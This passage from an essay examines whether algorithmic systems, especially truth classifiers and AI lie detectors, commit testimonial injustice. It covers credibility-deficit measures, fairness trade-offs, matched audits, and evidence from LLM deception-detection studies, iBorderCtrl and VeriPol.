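In their other case, which is imaginary, the head of an art history department tells the dean that a colleague's departure would be a serious loss. An analytics tool predicts no effect on the university's reputation, and the dean declines to make a counter-offer. Such tools often miss exhibition catalogues and undervalue older work, both of which matter in art history. Symons and Alvarado ask the reader to replace the software with a consultant who knows nothing about the field and arrives with a checklist and a calculator. If the dean preferred the consultant's number to the head's judgement, the mistake would be obvious, and the head could at least dispute the criteria.

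The comparison is persuasive, but the dean wrongs the head in both versions, so the wrong doesn't depend on software. The tool makes the wrong harder to notice and contest. Symons and Alvarado go further, holding that these injustices are specific to data-driven technology because "no amount of education" can overcome its opacity. Yet they acknowledge in a footnote that trade secrecy was at the root of Rodriguez's case, and a legislature could abolish that secrecy.

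Their claim that the harm was an injustice also needs more evidence. The dean may simply have believed a sales pitch. To show that the head's subordinate position mattered, we would want to know whether the dean would have set aside a fellow dean's opinion just as readily.

### Too much credit for the machine

In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) put the system's audience in the place of the missing hearer. They argue that testimonial injustice in the algorithmic setting "requires a credibility excess assigned to the algorithm", meaning that people believe the account that comes through the technology over the person it discredits. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed distinguish two forms of this injustice.

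In amplified testimonial injustice, a model reproduces and spreads prejudiced accounts from its training data. The evidence offered for this comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In January 2023 its staff gave GPT-3.5 prompts based on 100 false narratives, and the model repeated 80 of them. In March GPT-4 repeated all 100. Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. One output claimed that victims of the 2018 Parkland school shooting and their grieving families were hired actors. Anyone who believed that would dismiss what the real witnesses said.

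Manipulative testimonial injustice occurs when someone deliberately uses generative AI to fabricate material that discredits a person or group. Users of the forum 4chan, for example, circulated a guide to making racist propaganda with Microsoft's image generator. Kay and colleagues also include cases where people dismiss genuine recordings as AI fakes, as a congressional candidate in Missouri did with the video of George Floyd's murder.

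The manipulative form fits Fricker's account badly. Symons and Alvarado describe her example of a liar who sets out to make one person doubt another. The person who believes the lie misjudges the victim's credibility, perhaps blamelessly, but the liar does not. "Epistemic injustice" is Fricker's broader term for wrongs done to people as knowers, and she wants to reserve it for what the deceived person does to the victim. By that standard, someone who makes a fake video commits a serious deception, and any testimonial injustice comes later, if prejudice helps the audience to believe it. The amplified form fits better, since the people who wrote the training text may well have been prejudiced. But a model that repeats a slander to a tester hasn't yet damaged anyone's credibility, and Kay and colleagues call the NewsGuard exercise a simulation rather than an authentic instance.

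Requiring a credibility excess in every case also seems too strong. A clerk may think a score is worthless but follow it because doing so is mandatory. The claimant's testimony then has no effect on the decision, although the clerk doesn't give the machine too much credit. One could reply that the institution gave the machine too much credit. That seems right, but then the evidence is in the institution's rules more than in the clerk's beliefs.

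Filters raise a similar problem, because a complaint can sit at the bottom of a queue without anyone forming an opinion of the person who made it. Excess credibility can still matter there. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) argues that where attention is scarce, unearned credibility for dominant users can directly create a deficit for marginalised ones. Fricker's view that credibility isn't a finite good doesn't help people whose messages are competing for an official's limited time.

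### Automated prejudice, or an analogy with it

In *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, Mollema (2025) sorts these proposals into a single scheme and refers to classification systems' "discriminatory automation of testimonial prejudice". Mollema calls AI systems "quasi-knowers" because they carry out operations such as classification on data, for purposes such as inquiry, and so have limited epistemic agency but no intentions. Mollema places the amplified and manipulative forms under testimonial injustice, which the taxonomy still defines as a credibility deficit caused by prejudice.

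In one of Mollema's examples, an immigrant named Immanuel asks a city's chatbot about housing in the centre. Contrary to the city's policy, the chatbot replies that immigrants shouldn't live there because they are associated with crime. The reply is false and insulting, and it carries the city's authority. But Immanuel had only asked a question, so he had made no claim that could be disbelieved.

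Mollema takes a better example from Martin Miragoli, in which an automated asylum system rejects an applicant's statement even though what the applicant said should secure protection. Miragoli calls this testimonial spurning, and it doesn't require the software to believe or disbelieve anything. The form Miragoli studies does require active ignorance, meaning that someone doesn't know and doesn't want to know. The authority that runs the system could be ignorant in this way, but it's hard to see how the software could be.

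The phrase "automation of prejudice" makes sense if it describes effects. A model can carry out the prejudice of the people whose decisions it learned from, even if it has no beliefs of its own. Whether it does so in a given case depends on whether prejudice shaped those decisions.

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses an audit in which Wilson and Caliskan used three language models to match 554 résumés with 571 job descriptions, changing only the names on the résumés. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the racial comparisons. They favoured white men's names over black men's names in all 27 combinations of model and occupation.

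Karnatak and colleagues find this "structurally analogous" to pre-emptive testimonial injustice, because a candidate's name changes the chance that a recruiter will ever see their qualifications. But they don't attribute prejudice or agency to the model, and they accept that searching résumés isn't a testimonial exchange. They call the result a "visibility deficit".

This is probably the most defensible description of what the software does, because an auditor can check it from the outputs alone. It holds whether the models learned social stereotypes or merely responded to how common the names were, which the audit couldn't determine. But the analogy doesn't show that anyone wronged the candidates. An office that opens its post in alphabetical order might also disadvantage some ethnic groups, and would fit the same structure. An accusation would also have to establish who chose the ranking,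 what they knew, and how recruiters used it.

### One claimant, six verdicts

Suppose a benefits office trains a truth classifier on 2,000 old decisions about whether claimants lived alone. Half of the claimants were immigrants who used an interpreter. In each half, 900 told the truth and 100 lied. The officers caught every liar, but also disbelieved 180 honest claimants who used an interpreter and 45 who didn't. They therefore recorded 28% of the claimants who used an interpreter and 14.5% of the others as untruthful, though the true figure is 10% in both groups.

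A model that learns to predict these labels will look accurate when the office tests it against its own records. Leila uses an interpreter and does live alone, but the model gives her a high score for untruthfulness. Her caseworker, who has nothing against immigrants, follows the score and refuses the claim.

| View | Whom it would hold to have wronged Leila | What its defender would have to show |
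|---|---|---|
| Fricker's original condition | The caseworker, if anyone | Identity prejudice led the caseworker to accept the score |
| Ma and Valton | Perhaps the model, with its designers or the office responsible | The score functions as a belief, and forming it wrongs her |
| Symons and Alvarado | The office | It had no good reason to rank the score above her word, and her subordinate position explains why it did |
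| Kay and colleagues | The people who trusted the score | They gave it more credit than it had earned, at her expense |
| Mollema | The system, as an actor of a limited kind, and the institution behind it | Prejudice shaped the old decisions, and the model passes it on |
| Karnatak and colleagues | Nobody, on the analogy alone | Changing only a sign of her identity changes whether her evidence gets considered |

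The office seems to have wronged Leila. It treated old decisions as the truth, though it could have reinvestigated a sample of them, and it let the resulting score settle claims. Hummel's point about warranted discounting doesn't justify this. Hummel uses Morten Fibieger Byskov's example of airline passengers, who have a great interest in a safe flight but no knowledge that would entitle them to a say in flying the plane. But Leila is the best-placed witness to who lives in her home, and the score reflects only how officers treated people like her.

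If the office had checked the labels against independent evidence and found no sign of trouble, it would have a defence, and nobody would be to blame for the harm Leila suffered. The officers may also have had no prejudice for the model to automate, if the old pattern arose because poor interpreting made honest people sound inconsistent. The wider accounts could still fault the office for failing to find out what caused the pattern. So the objector is right that the classifier committed no testimonial injustice, but one could still have occurred.

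### What the label changes

Calling Leila's case an inaccuracy focuses attention on whoever built the model, and calling it discrimination focuses attention on the gap between groups. Calling it testimonial injustice also draws attention to the managers who decided how much a claimant's word would count against a score. This charge doesn't justify calling the caseworker a bigot, and Hummel's demand for evidence is a useful protection against that accusation.

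The label also affects redress. Imagine that the office retrains the model until it wrongly disbelieves 12.5% of honest claimants in each group. This closes the gap, but in a caseload like the old one the model would still disbelieve 225 of 1,800 honest people, as many as the officers did. Paying Leila what she is owed would make up her financial loss, but like Chris, she could be paid and still not be believed. She needs someone to consider what she said and to correct the file that records her as a liar. The training data should be corrected too, or the next model will learn from her rejected claim that people like her lie. None of this means the office must scrap the system. Hummel argues that even a proven epistemic injustice may have to be weighed against other goods, such as better care in medicine.

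The model's flags would match the office's records, so comparing the two would not reveal testimonial injustice. An audit looking for it would first check some of the old refusals against independent evidence, such as home visits. It would then change only the mention of an interpreter in the statement and see whether the score changed.

It would also have to watch the caseworkers. Suppose they often overrule a high score when a fluent speaker produces a good document, but let the score stand when a claimant with an interpreter produces an equally good one. The software doesn't account for that difference, because the scores and documents are alike. Prejudice among the caseworkers is then a serious possibility, and Fricker's original condition may apply after all.

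## How can a credibility deficit be measured?

An audit of the office that refused Leila's claim would need a way to put a number on how far her credibility fell short. In *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Camilla Quaresmini, Lisa Piccinin and Valentina Breschi propose a simple one. They compare the level of some good that a person ought to have with the level the person actually has:

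deficit = |ideal − actual|

In testimonial injustice, the credibility deficit is |*r* − *c*|, where *r* is the speaker's reliability, which is the ideal level of credibility, and *c* is the credibility the hearer actually assigns.

### Reliability minus credibility

Because the formula uses an absolute value, it doesn't distinguish a credibility deficit from an excess. If a speaker is right 80% of the time, the formula gives 0.2 whether a hearer gives her a credibility of 0.6 (a deficit) or 1.0 (an excess). Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi specify that *c* is below *r* in testimonial injustice, but the general formula doesn't include that condition. They presumably dropped the sign because they apply the formula to twelve kinds of epistemic injustice, including one in which people have to contribute too much, such as by doing unpaid work educating others about oppression. The signed difference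 *r* − *c* gives +0.2 for the deficit and −0.2 for the excess.

Deficits and excesses can cancel out when the differences between speakers' credibility scores and their accuracy are averaged. If two speakers are each right 80% of the time and receive scores of 0.6 and 1.0, the first has a deficit of 0.2 and the second an excess of 0.2, but the average difference is zero. So an audit should add up deficits and excesses separately.

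The credibility someone deserves depends on the evidence as well as their reliability, as it did for Trevis Williams. So *r* is best read as the credibility that everything known about the speaker and the claim would warrant. A positive difference shows that there is a deficit but doesn't identify its cause.

What counts as *c* depends on the system. A truth classifier's score can serve as *c* directly. A face match or risk score doesn't rate the person's credibility, so an auditor has to measure how far officials believe the person after seeing the output. With a filter, *c* may not exist, because nobody has judged the person's credibility. The version of the formula for testimonial quieting fits filters better because it compares what a speaker could contribute with what the audience takes up. For example, an auditor could count how many of the points an asylum seeker made in an interview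 appear in the summary.

The approach grew out of models of how technologies spread. Quaresmini, Villa and colleagues introduced a notion of epistemic fairness for people deciding whether to adopt greener transport in *The role of epistemic fairness in dynamics models to support sustainable mobility*. Villa, Quaresmini and colleagues (2025) developed it more fully in *The epistemic dimension of algorithmic fairness*. In their model, a person adopts a technology, such as an electric car, once enough of their neighbours have, with each neighbour weighted by their credibility. Credibility equals reliability, halved for each marginalised group the neighbour belongs to, so an engineer with a reliability of 0.8 who belongs to two such groups has a credibility of 0.2. The network is epistemically fair if everyone's credibility equals their reliability.

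The halving is an assumption, so the model doesn't measure how large real deficits are, but it does show their consequences. In a simulated network of 20 people with two early adopters, everyone had adopted after seven rounds when all were equally credible, and after eight when the early adopters were less credible than the rest. Villa and colleagues call the equal case fair, which conflicts with their own definition because everyone in it has the same deficit. A uniform deficit doesn't change the model's result, since only the neighbours' relative credibility matters. In a benefits office, however, it would make every honest claimant more likely to lose.

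### Deficits that pass a fairness test

Standard fairness tests ask whether some rate, such as the error rate, is equal across groups at a given moment. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi argue that a system can pass these tests and distribute credibility badly. Their example is a professional network that promotes equal shares of men's and women's good posts. Promotion brings readers, and readers make later promotion more likely. Suppose 100 women and 100 men write equally good posts every week, and the platform promotes 50 people from each group. It passes the test every week even if it always promotes the same 50 women and never the other 50. To detect this, Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi borrow measures from economics such as the Gini index, which is zero when everyone has the same amount and rises as a larger share goes to fewer people.

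This is a good argument about repeated ranking. The retrained model is a simpler example for one-off claims like Leila's. It would pass because it misclassified honest claimants equally often in both groups.

Their simulation has 100 people in two equal groups, connected mainly to members of their own group. Over 50 steps, each person's opinion moves towards those of the people they pay attention to. The platform either leaves the network alone, periodically amplifies one group's influence, or amplifies a random half of the population. Both kinds of amplification made attention more unequal. Amplifying a random half increased overall inequality more, but amplifying one group separated the groups far more, so an auditor who looked only at overall inequality would pick out the wrong policy. The simulation shows how the indices behave when applied to attention and opinions, but nobody in it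 says anything true or false, and it does not include *r* − *c*.

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi admit that a gap in credibility doesn't capture what makes the treatment wrongful, and they leave credibility excess for later work. Their method also needs a measurable stand-in for credibility, and they warn that a poor one can hide the harm it is meant to detect. The indices summarise a whole population in one number, and the framework doesn't yet cover people who belong to several disadvantaged groups.

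### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups file a claim with a benefits office, and 800 in each group are telling the truth. A truth classifier labels 90% of the truthful claimants in group A as truthful, but only 70% of those in group B. It labels 70% of the false claims in each group as false.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful claimants labelled untruthful | 80 | 240 |
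| Wrongful disbelief rate | 10% | 30% |
| Share of "untruthful" labels that fall on truthful people | 36% | 63% |
| False claims missed | 60 | 60 |
| Share of "truthful" labels that are correct | 92% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 70% |
| Average *r* − *c* | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The wrongful disbelief rate is an honest claimant's risk of not being believed, and it is three times as high in group B. The third row matters most to a caseworker deciding how much to trust a label. In group B, most "untruthful" labels are wrong.

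Accuracy shows that the tool works worse for group B but not who is harmed by its errors, because a missed false claim counts the same as a disbelieved honest person. An office that believed everyone would be 80% accurate, which is better than the tool's accuracy in group B. If the office published only the combined figure of 78%, readers couldn't see the difference between the groups.

The last row treats a "truthful" label as full credibility and an "untruthful" one as none. In group A, 80% of claimants are truthful and 78% are labeled "truthful", so the average of *r* − *c* is only 0.02, because the 60 liars labeled "truthful" offset most of the 80 honest people labeled "untruthful". Averaging the absolute differences instead gives the error rate, 14% in group A and 30% in group B, which still combines both kinds of mistake. To isolate the harm to honest people, the auditor has to average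 *r* − *c* over truthful claimants only. This gives the wrongful disbelief rates, 0.10 in group A and 0.30 in group B.

### Different base rates

The two groups have the same share of false claims, so a better tool could in principle equalise every row of the table. This is generally impossible when base rates differ, as Stewart and Nielsen showed for credibility. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) likewise proved that risk scores can be calibrated and have balanced errors across groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

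Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation for yes-or-no labels that makes the reason easier to see. Let *p* be the base rate of false claims, *w* the wrongful disbelief rate, *h* the share of false claims the tool catches, and *t* the share of "untruthful" labels that fall on truthful people. Then:

*w* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) × *h*

If *p* differs between two groups, then *w*, *t* and *h* can't all be the same in both. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 claims in a group C are false. If the tool makes errors at the same rates as in group A, it labels 60 honest people and 280 liars untruthful, so 18% of those labels are wrong, compared with 36% in group A. For the labels to be wrong equally often in both groups while the tool still catches 70% of false claims, it would have to disbelieve 160 of group C's 600 honest claimants, raising their wrongful disbelief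 rate from 10% to 27%.

Chouldechova was explaining a dispute about COMPAS, a score used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Black and white defendants with high scores reoffended at about the same rate, but among those who didn't reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high score.

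The measure to prioritize depends on the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that equal false positive rates matter for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. By the same reasoning, the wrongful disbelief rate should take priority when a label can end someone's claim. However, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

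*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out that the theorem constrains a single output, so a system can partly avoid the conflict by producing calibrated scores alongside labels with equal error rates. But equal error rates are not always an improvement. In a computed example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, with base rates of 50% and 30%, lowering the second group's cut-off raises its false positive rate to the first group's 26.9%, which flags more innocent people in the second group and spares nobody in the first.

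### When nobody knows who told the truth

The worked example stipulates who was honest, but an office rarely knows this. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that collecting the true outcomes is often difficult, expensive or unethical, so developers train models on historical data instead. Studies of COMPAS, for instance, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, though police don't arrest everyone who offends. For testimony, the usual substitute is a past decision about whether to believe someone, as in Leila's office, and that decision may have been prejudiced.

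*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) uses two criminal justice data sets to show that even small errors in the records can overturn a finding. Suppose the tool wrongly disbelieves 80 of 800 honest people in group A (10%) and 120 of 800 in group B (15%). Earlier officers wrongly recorded 44 of those 120 as liars, and the tool learned to look for the same signs. An audit against the records counts these 44 as correct detections. It therefore finds 76 wrongful labels among the 756 people in group B recorded as honest, which is 10%, and detects no gap between the groups. The paper proposes a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how a finding would change under different assumptions about errors in the records. This shows how fragile the finding is but can't establish whether those errors occurred.

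A credibility deficit is also hard to measure because an office seldom learns whether the claimants it refused were honest, though it may later discover that a claim it paid was false. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a system tuned to look fair among accepted people can mask the true disparity. In the worked example, 92% of accepted claims in group A were true and 90% in group B, so a follow-up of accepted claims would suggest that the tool treated the groups almost equally. Auditors can use another model to estimate the missing outcomes, but that model's errors may distort the result.

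*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) defines unfairness as the gap between the decision a person deserved and the one on record, which is close to *r* − *c*. The paper notes that the deserved decision is hard to identify because nobody observes it. The most direct solution is to reinvestigate a random sample of claims, as Leila's office could have done, but this is expensive and, for a report of pain, impossible.

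### Matched audits

A matched audit avoids the problem by giving the system the same statement twice and changing only who is supposed to have made it. Whatever credibility *r* the statement warrants, both versions share it. If the system gives them *c*₁ and *c*₂, then *r* drops out of the comparison:

(*r* − *c*₂) − (*r* − *c*₁) = *c*₁ − *c*₂

This assumes that the speaker's identity isn't evidence of whether a statement is true. If one group makes more false claims than another, a calibrated system may score identical statements differently depending on who makes them. Whether that is fair depends on whether it is fair to judge individuals by accurate generalisations about their group.

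Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, used this method on language models that rate how urgently emergency patients need care. This task isn't a credibility judgement, but the audit shows that matching can reveal bias that an audit of calibration alone would miss. The researchers built 9,346 pairs of cases from a Boston hospital's records, changing only the patient's gender and first name. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of five models tested, rated the two versions differently in 12% of the pairs, and in those pairs it gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. Yet the model was well calibrated by gender, since the hospital had admitted women and men with the same rating at nearly equal rates. The matched comparison also didn't depend on the nurses' original ratings, which may themselves be biased.

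The number of changed ratings can be misleading by itself. Nemotron-3-Super changed 44% of its ratings, but the changes tilted only slightly against men. Gemini-3-Flash changed 18.5% of its ratings when Young and Matthews replaced a name with another of the same gender and race, compared with 0.4% when they repeated an identical case. Ratings may change because a model is unstable, so an audit needs to include irrelevant changes for comparison and should report the direction of the differences.

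A matched audit also can't measure the size of anyone's deficit. If a system gives one version of a statement 0.8 and the other 0.6, the second speaker may have a deficit, the first may have an excess, or both may be true. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using invented reports that were true 80% of the time, so the researchers knew how much trust was warranted.

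Audits that swap names have further limits. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) cautions that its labels describe associations with names, not individual identities. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), some comparisons used three names each, and dropping one name could reverse the direction of a small effect. The same paper is about audits that expire because a provider changes a model but keeps the model's name.

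Tests that use identical wording can also miss a deficit. If a tool penalises the halting phrasing of interpreted speech, swapping names on a fluent statement will not reveal it. The auditor has to vary the wording too, and someone must then judge whether the two versions make the same claim. The auditor also has to test the officials who use the tool's output, as with Leila's caseworkers.

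## Can software tell honest statements from lies, and for whom does it fail?

People are only slightly better than chance at spotting lies. In a 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, judges correctly distinguished truths from lies about 54% of the time. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) uses this meta-analysis as its human benchmark. People also tend to presume that others are honest, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine calls the truth default. This usually serves them well because most of what they hear is true.

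A judge's presumption about whether people are honest matters more to an honest speaker than the judge's 54% accuracy. Suppose two judges each hear 100 truths and 100 lies, and each gets 54% right. The first believes 70% of the statements, including 74 of the truths. The second believes 30%, including 34 of the truths. The wrongful disbelief rate is 26% with the first judge and 66% with the second.

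### What the detectors measure

Video systems track small movements of the facial muscles, including "micro-expressions" that last a fraction of a second. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that liars feel strong emotions when much is at stake, and that these emotions show involuntarily on their faces. Deception researchers now hold this theory in low regard, according to a survey cited in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026). One problem is that an honest person who fears not being believed may be just as frightened as a liar.

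Audio systems measure pitch, speaking rate and pauses, often on the assumption that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. But rehearsal can make a lie easier to tell, and an honest speaker may pause to search for a word.

Text classifiers count words and grammatical forms. They need no theory of lying, but they rely on future liars writing like the liars in the training data. Other methods measure how much detail an account contains, on the theory that honest people remember more and are willing to offer facts that someone could check.

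A language model can use several of these cues at once. Miah and colleagues asked three models to justify their verdicts and looked at which cues the justifications mentioned. Llama 3.1 cited specific detail, or the lack of it, when judging 86 hotel reviews. It called 67 deceptive because they lacked detail, and 13 of those were genuine. It called the other 19 truthful because they were specific, and 7 of those were fake. Vagueness was a worse guide in videos of people describing someone they knew. Llama called 16 speakers deceptive for being vague, and 11 of them were honest. One honest speaker said that his friends dropped someone because of "that whole reason", without explaining the reason. Models also labelled honest speakers deceptive for saying "um" and for praising a best friend too warmly. The reasons models give are only a rough guide to what produced their verdicts.

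### Recent tests of language models

Miah and colleagues tested models on three English-language datasets. With labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-4o correctly classified 79.6% of 121 courtroom clips, 74.5% of 1,600 hotel reviews and 55.7% of 320 videos about friends and acquaintances. It used transcripts of the clips and videos, and models that also processed the video or audio did no better, and usually did worse, unless researchers trained them for the task. The paper reports only overall accuracy, not separate figures for truths and lies, so we don't know how often the models judged honest statements to be lies.

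In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) report 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. It was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people described their feelings about friends, and in that case it tended to believe the speakers. When people were questioned about cheating, it judged that more than three-quarters of them had cheated and lied about it. Higley (2025), in a university article about the research, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that in one experiment the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths.

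An AI judge that correctly labels 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of honest statements can look passable when half the statements are lies, because its overall accuracy is about 53%. When Markowitz and Levine used a realistic share of lies, so that most interviewees were honest, accuracy fell to 15.9%. People score over 70% on the same kind of interview.

In the 2026 study, Markowitz and Levine tried to help the models by giving them theories of deception. They had four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) judge 700 statements from five published datasets under each of seven theories. The prompt always described the theory's core principles, and in half the runs it also included six passages retrieved from the theory's literature. The passages barely changed overall accuracy, which was 54.6% without them and 54.5% with them. With the passages, the models correctly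 identified fewer truths (59.7%, down from 62.1%) and more lies (47.0%, up from 43.8%).

The choice of theory mattered much more to honest speakers, as the pooled results show.

| Theory in the prompt | Its main idea | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | Most communication is honest | 89% | 13% | 51% |
| Information manipulation | Liars omit, evade or obscure | 68% | 31% | 49% |
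| Four-factor theory | Lying causes arousal, emotion, effort and attempts at control | 60% | 44% | 52% |
| Interpersonal deception | Liars adjust to the listener's reactions | 58% | 40% | 49% |
| Ekman's leakage approach | Hidden emotions show | 58% | 47% | 52% |
| Details and complications | Honest accounts are richer | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Verifiability approach | Honest people give details that could be checked | 39% | 78% | 59% |

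The last column, calculated from the study's figures, gives truths and lies equal weight. This matters because 416 of the 700 statements were true, so a program that always answered "truthful" would have scored 59%. None of the seven theories had a higher overall score, though the two that rely on detail seem to have picked up a weak signal. The others mainly changed how readily the models believed people. An honest speaker's chance of being disbelieved ranged from 11% to 61% depending on a paragraph in the prompt, which the speaker would normally never see.

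All these models are weaker than the best available at the end of 2026, so the scores may understate what current systems can do. Even so, a better model can help only so much if it has just the statement, without evidence or a confession, which Markowitz and Levine note are the two best ways to detect a lie.

### Why accuracy on one dataset seldom carries over

Each dataset needs a way to label lies, and a model can learn patterns that come from the labeling method rather than from lying. The courtroom dataset labels clips by the outcome of the trial, treating a guilty verdict as a sign of deception and an acquittal or exoneration as a sign of truth. If a court wrongly convicted someone, the dataset may label their honest denial a lie, and a model that classifies it as a lie is then scored as correct.

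In the hotel dataset, paid participants invented the fake reviews, while the genuine ones came from sites such as TripAdvisor. A model can therefore do well by recognising the paid writers' style. Miah and colleagues found a hint of this when they retrieved the ten reviews most similar to each fake one, using a search that did not assess honesty. On average, about seven of the ten were also fake, compared with half of the whole dataset. Showing GPT-4o similar reviews with their labels raised its accuracy from 58.5% to 74.5%, but a benefits office has no reason to expect a dishonest claimant to write like someone paid to invent a hotel stay.

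In the friends dataset, researchers told the participants when to lie, and little was at stake. A video-only network that Miah and colleagues trained on each dataset separately reached 82% on the courtroom clips and 54% on the friends videos. The developers of VeriPol, the Spanish police tool, also retrained their method on several public datasets. *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2018) reports scores of 97.5% on 800 positive hotel reviews but 73% on 200 opinions about the death penalty. Even when retrained each time, the method worked better on some material than on other material. A tool moved to a new setting without retraining would presumably do worse.

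Classifiers can beat people at detecting lies in the kind of text the classifiers were trained on, as von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues found in an experiment on written statements. But a buyer can't tell from that result how the same tool would perform on asylum interviews or insurance claims.

### Who is wrongly disbelieved

The clearest pattern in the 2026 study is that the models often disbelieved people who honestly denied an accusation. One dataset has 112 interviews in which students denied cheating in a trivia game, and 94 of them were telling the truth. When the models worked from the theory descriptions alone, they disbelieved 65% to 76% of the honest students under five of the seven theories. Under four of those five, the same models believed at least 93% of honest hotel reviewers. The models may have been reacting more to the fact that the students were under suspicion than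 to what they said. If so, they would be least useful to people like Trevis Williams.

Differences between social groups are harder to establish. Miah and colleagues report results by model, dataset and cue, and Markowitz and Levine report them by model, dataset and theory, but neither separates speakers by race, native language or disability. The friends dataset includes demographic details about its speakers, so someone could compare results by race or gender fairly easily, but other comparisons would need new recordings.

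The cues themselves suggest which groups to test first:

- Someone speaking a second language, or someone who stutters, may hesitate more, and models often read hesitation as deception.
- A trauma survivor may have gaps in memory and give a vaguer account. Miah and colleagues point out that honest people can be vague because of the limits of memory.
- Gaze and facial movement may mislead a system about an autistic speaker, or about someone with facial paralysis, if it learned what honesty looks like from other people.
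- Norms about eye contact, emotion and how directly to answer vary between cultures, and a system trained in one may misread speakers from another.

These are predictions rather than measured differences, and some may be wrong. For instance, a language model might detect second-language speech and adjust for it.

Human screening also gives reason to test lie-detection software for group differences. Between 2007 and 2013, the US Transportation Security Administration spent $900 million on a programme that trained airport staff to look for 94 signs of bad intent, including micro-expressions. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* says the programme led to racial profiling and the agency had never scientifically validated it. Using software to look for the same signs would not fix either problem.

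In their 2025 experiments, Markowitz and Levine had Gemini adopt different personas, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, when judging honesty. The persona made no meaningful difference to the model's accuracy or to its bias towards judging statements honest or dishonest.

### iBorderCtrl

The European Union spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project to build a prototype lie detector for travellers. Before their trip, people were to answer standard questions at home by webcam, while software judged from their expressions and behaviour whether they were telling the truth. According to The Star's *EU's lie-detecting virtual border guards face court scrutiny* (2021), avatars asked the questions and the trial ended in 2019.

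Much of what is known about the project comes from *iBorderCtrl*, an account by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who sued to obtain the project's documents and strongly opposes the technology. Breyer reports that the only published scientific assessments came from Manchester Metropolitan University, a member of the project's consortium. The university's researchers had patented the technology and were selling it through a company called Silent Talker. The developers said they didn't know what the system treated as signs of deception, so nobody could have told a traveller what had counted against them.

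In 2019 the European Commission said that a technical review had confirmed the project's scientific assumptions, including the "statistical significance" of the deception detector, but it would not release the evaluation. Statistical significance would be a weak assurance, because a detector that is right 54% of the time will pass that test if enough people take part. An honest traveller would want to know the wrongful disbelief rate. According to Breyer, the home affairs commissioner admitted in answer to parliamentary questions that the project had not evaluated what share of respondents the software classed as potential liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about certain groups.

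ARTICLE 19's *EU: Court denies full transparency about emotion recognition* recounts how Breyer asked the EU's research agency for the project's documents. The agency gave him one in full and part of another, and withheld many more to protect the consortium's commercial interests. He sued in March 2019. In December 2021 the EU's General Court found that the agency hadn't adequately justified several of its refusals. The court ruled that the public could see passages about the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general, but it let the agency withhold information about iBorderCtrl itself, including its false positives, the risk of discrimination and any measures to reduce that risk.

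The agency then released many documents with heavy redactions. Breyer appealed, arguing that the public interest outweighed the commercial one. In September 2023 the Court of Justice refused full access but held that secrecy could cover only the "tools and technologies" developed in a project, not everything about it.

That leaves travellers with little information. The secret files discuss false positives, but if the commissioner's answer was right, they contain no measured error rate for the project, so opening them would not show how often the software had classified honest people as liars. The Commission maintained that iBorderCtrl was a research project with no plan to pilot or deploy a working system. Breyer replies that the consortium, in a communications plan the Commission had partly blacked out, acknowledged that using the technology at borders would need a new legal basis and proposed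 approaching legislators to encourage one.

### VeriPol

Much more is public about VeriPol's accuracy, at least in the laboratory. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues report that it classified 91.5% of 1,122 robbery reports correctly. It labelled about 10% of the true reports false and about 7% of the false reports true. On a subsample of 659 reports, the corresponding error rates were 11% and 4%. AlgorithmWatch gives similar figures but swaps them, with 5 in 100 true reports labelled false and 11 in 100 false reports labelled true, so it understates the risk to honest victims.

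Two police officers read the same 659 reports without knowing which were labelled false. One wrongly disbelieved 37% of the true reports and the other 61%. The officers were far less inclined to presume truth than people ordinarily are, perhaps because they were looking for fakes and more than half of the reports were labelled false. On these figures, VeriPol would have been much less likely than either officer to classify an honest victim's report as false.

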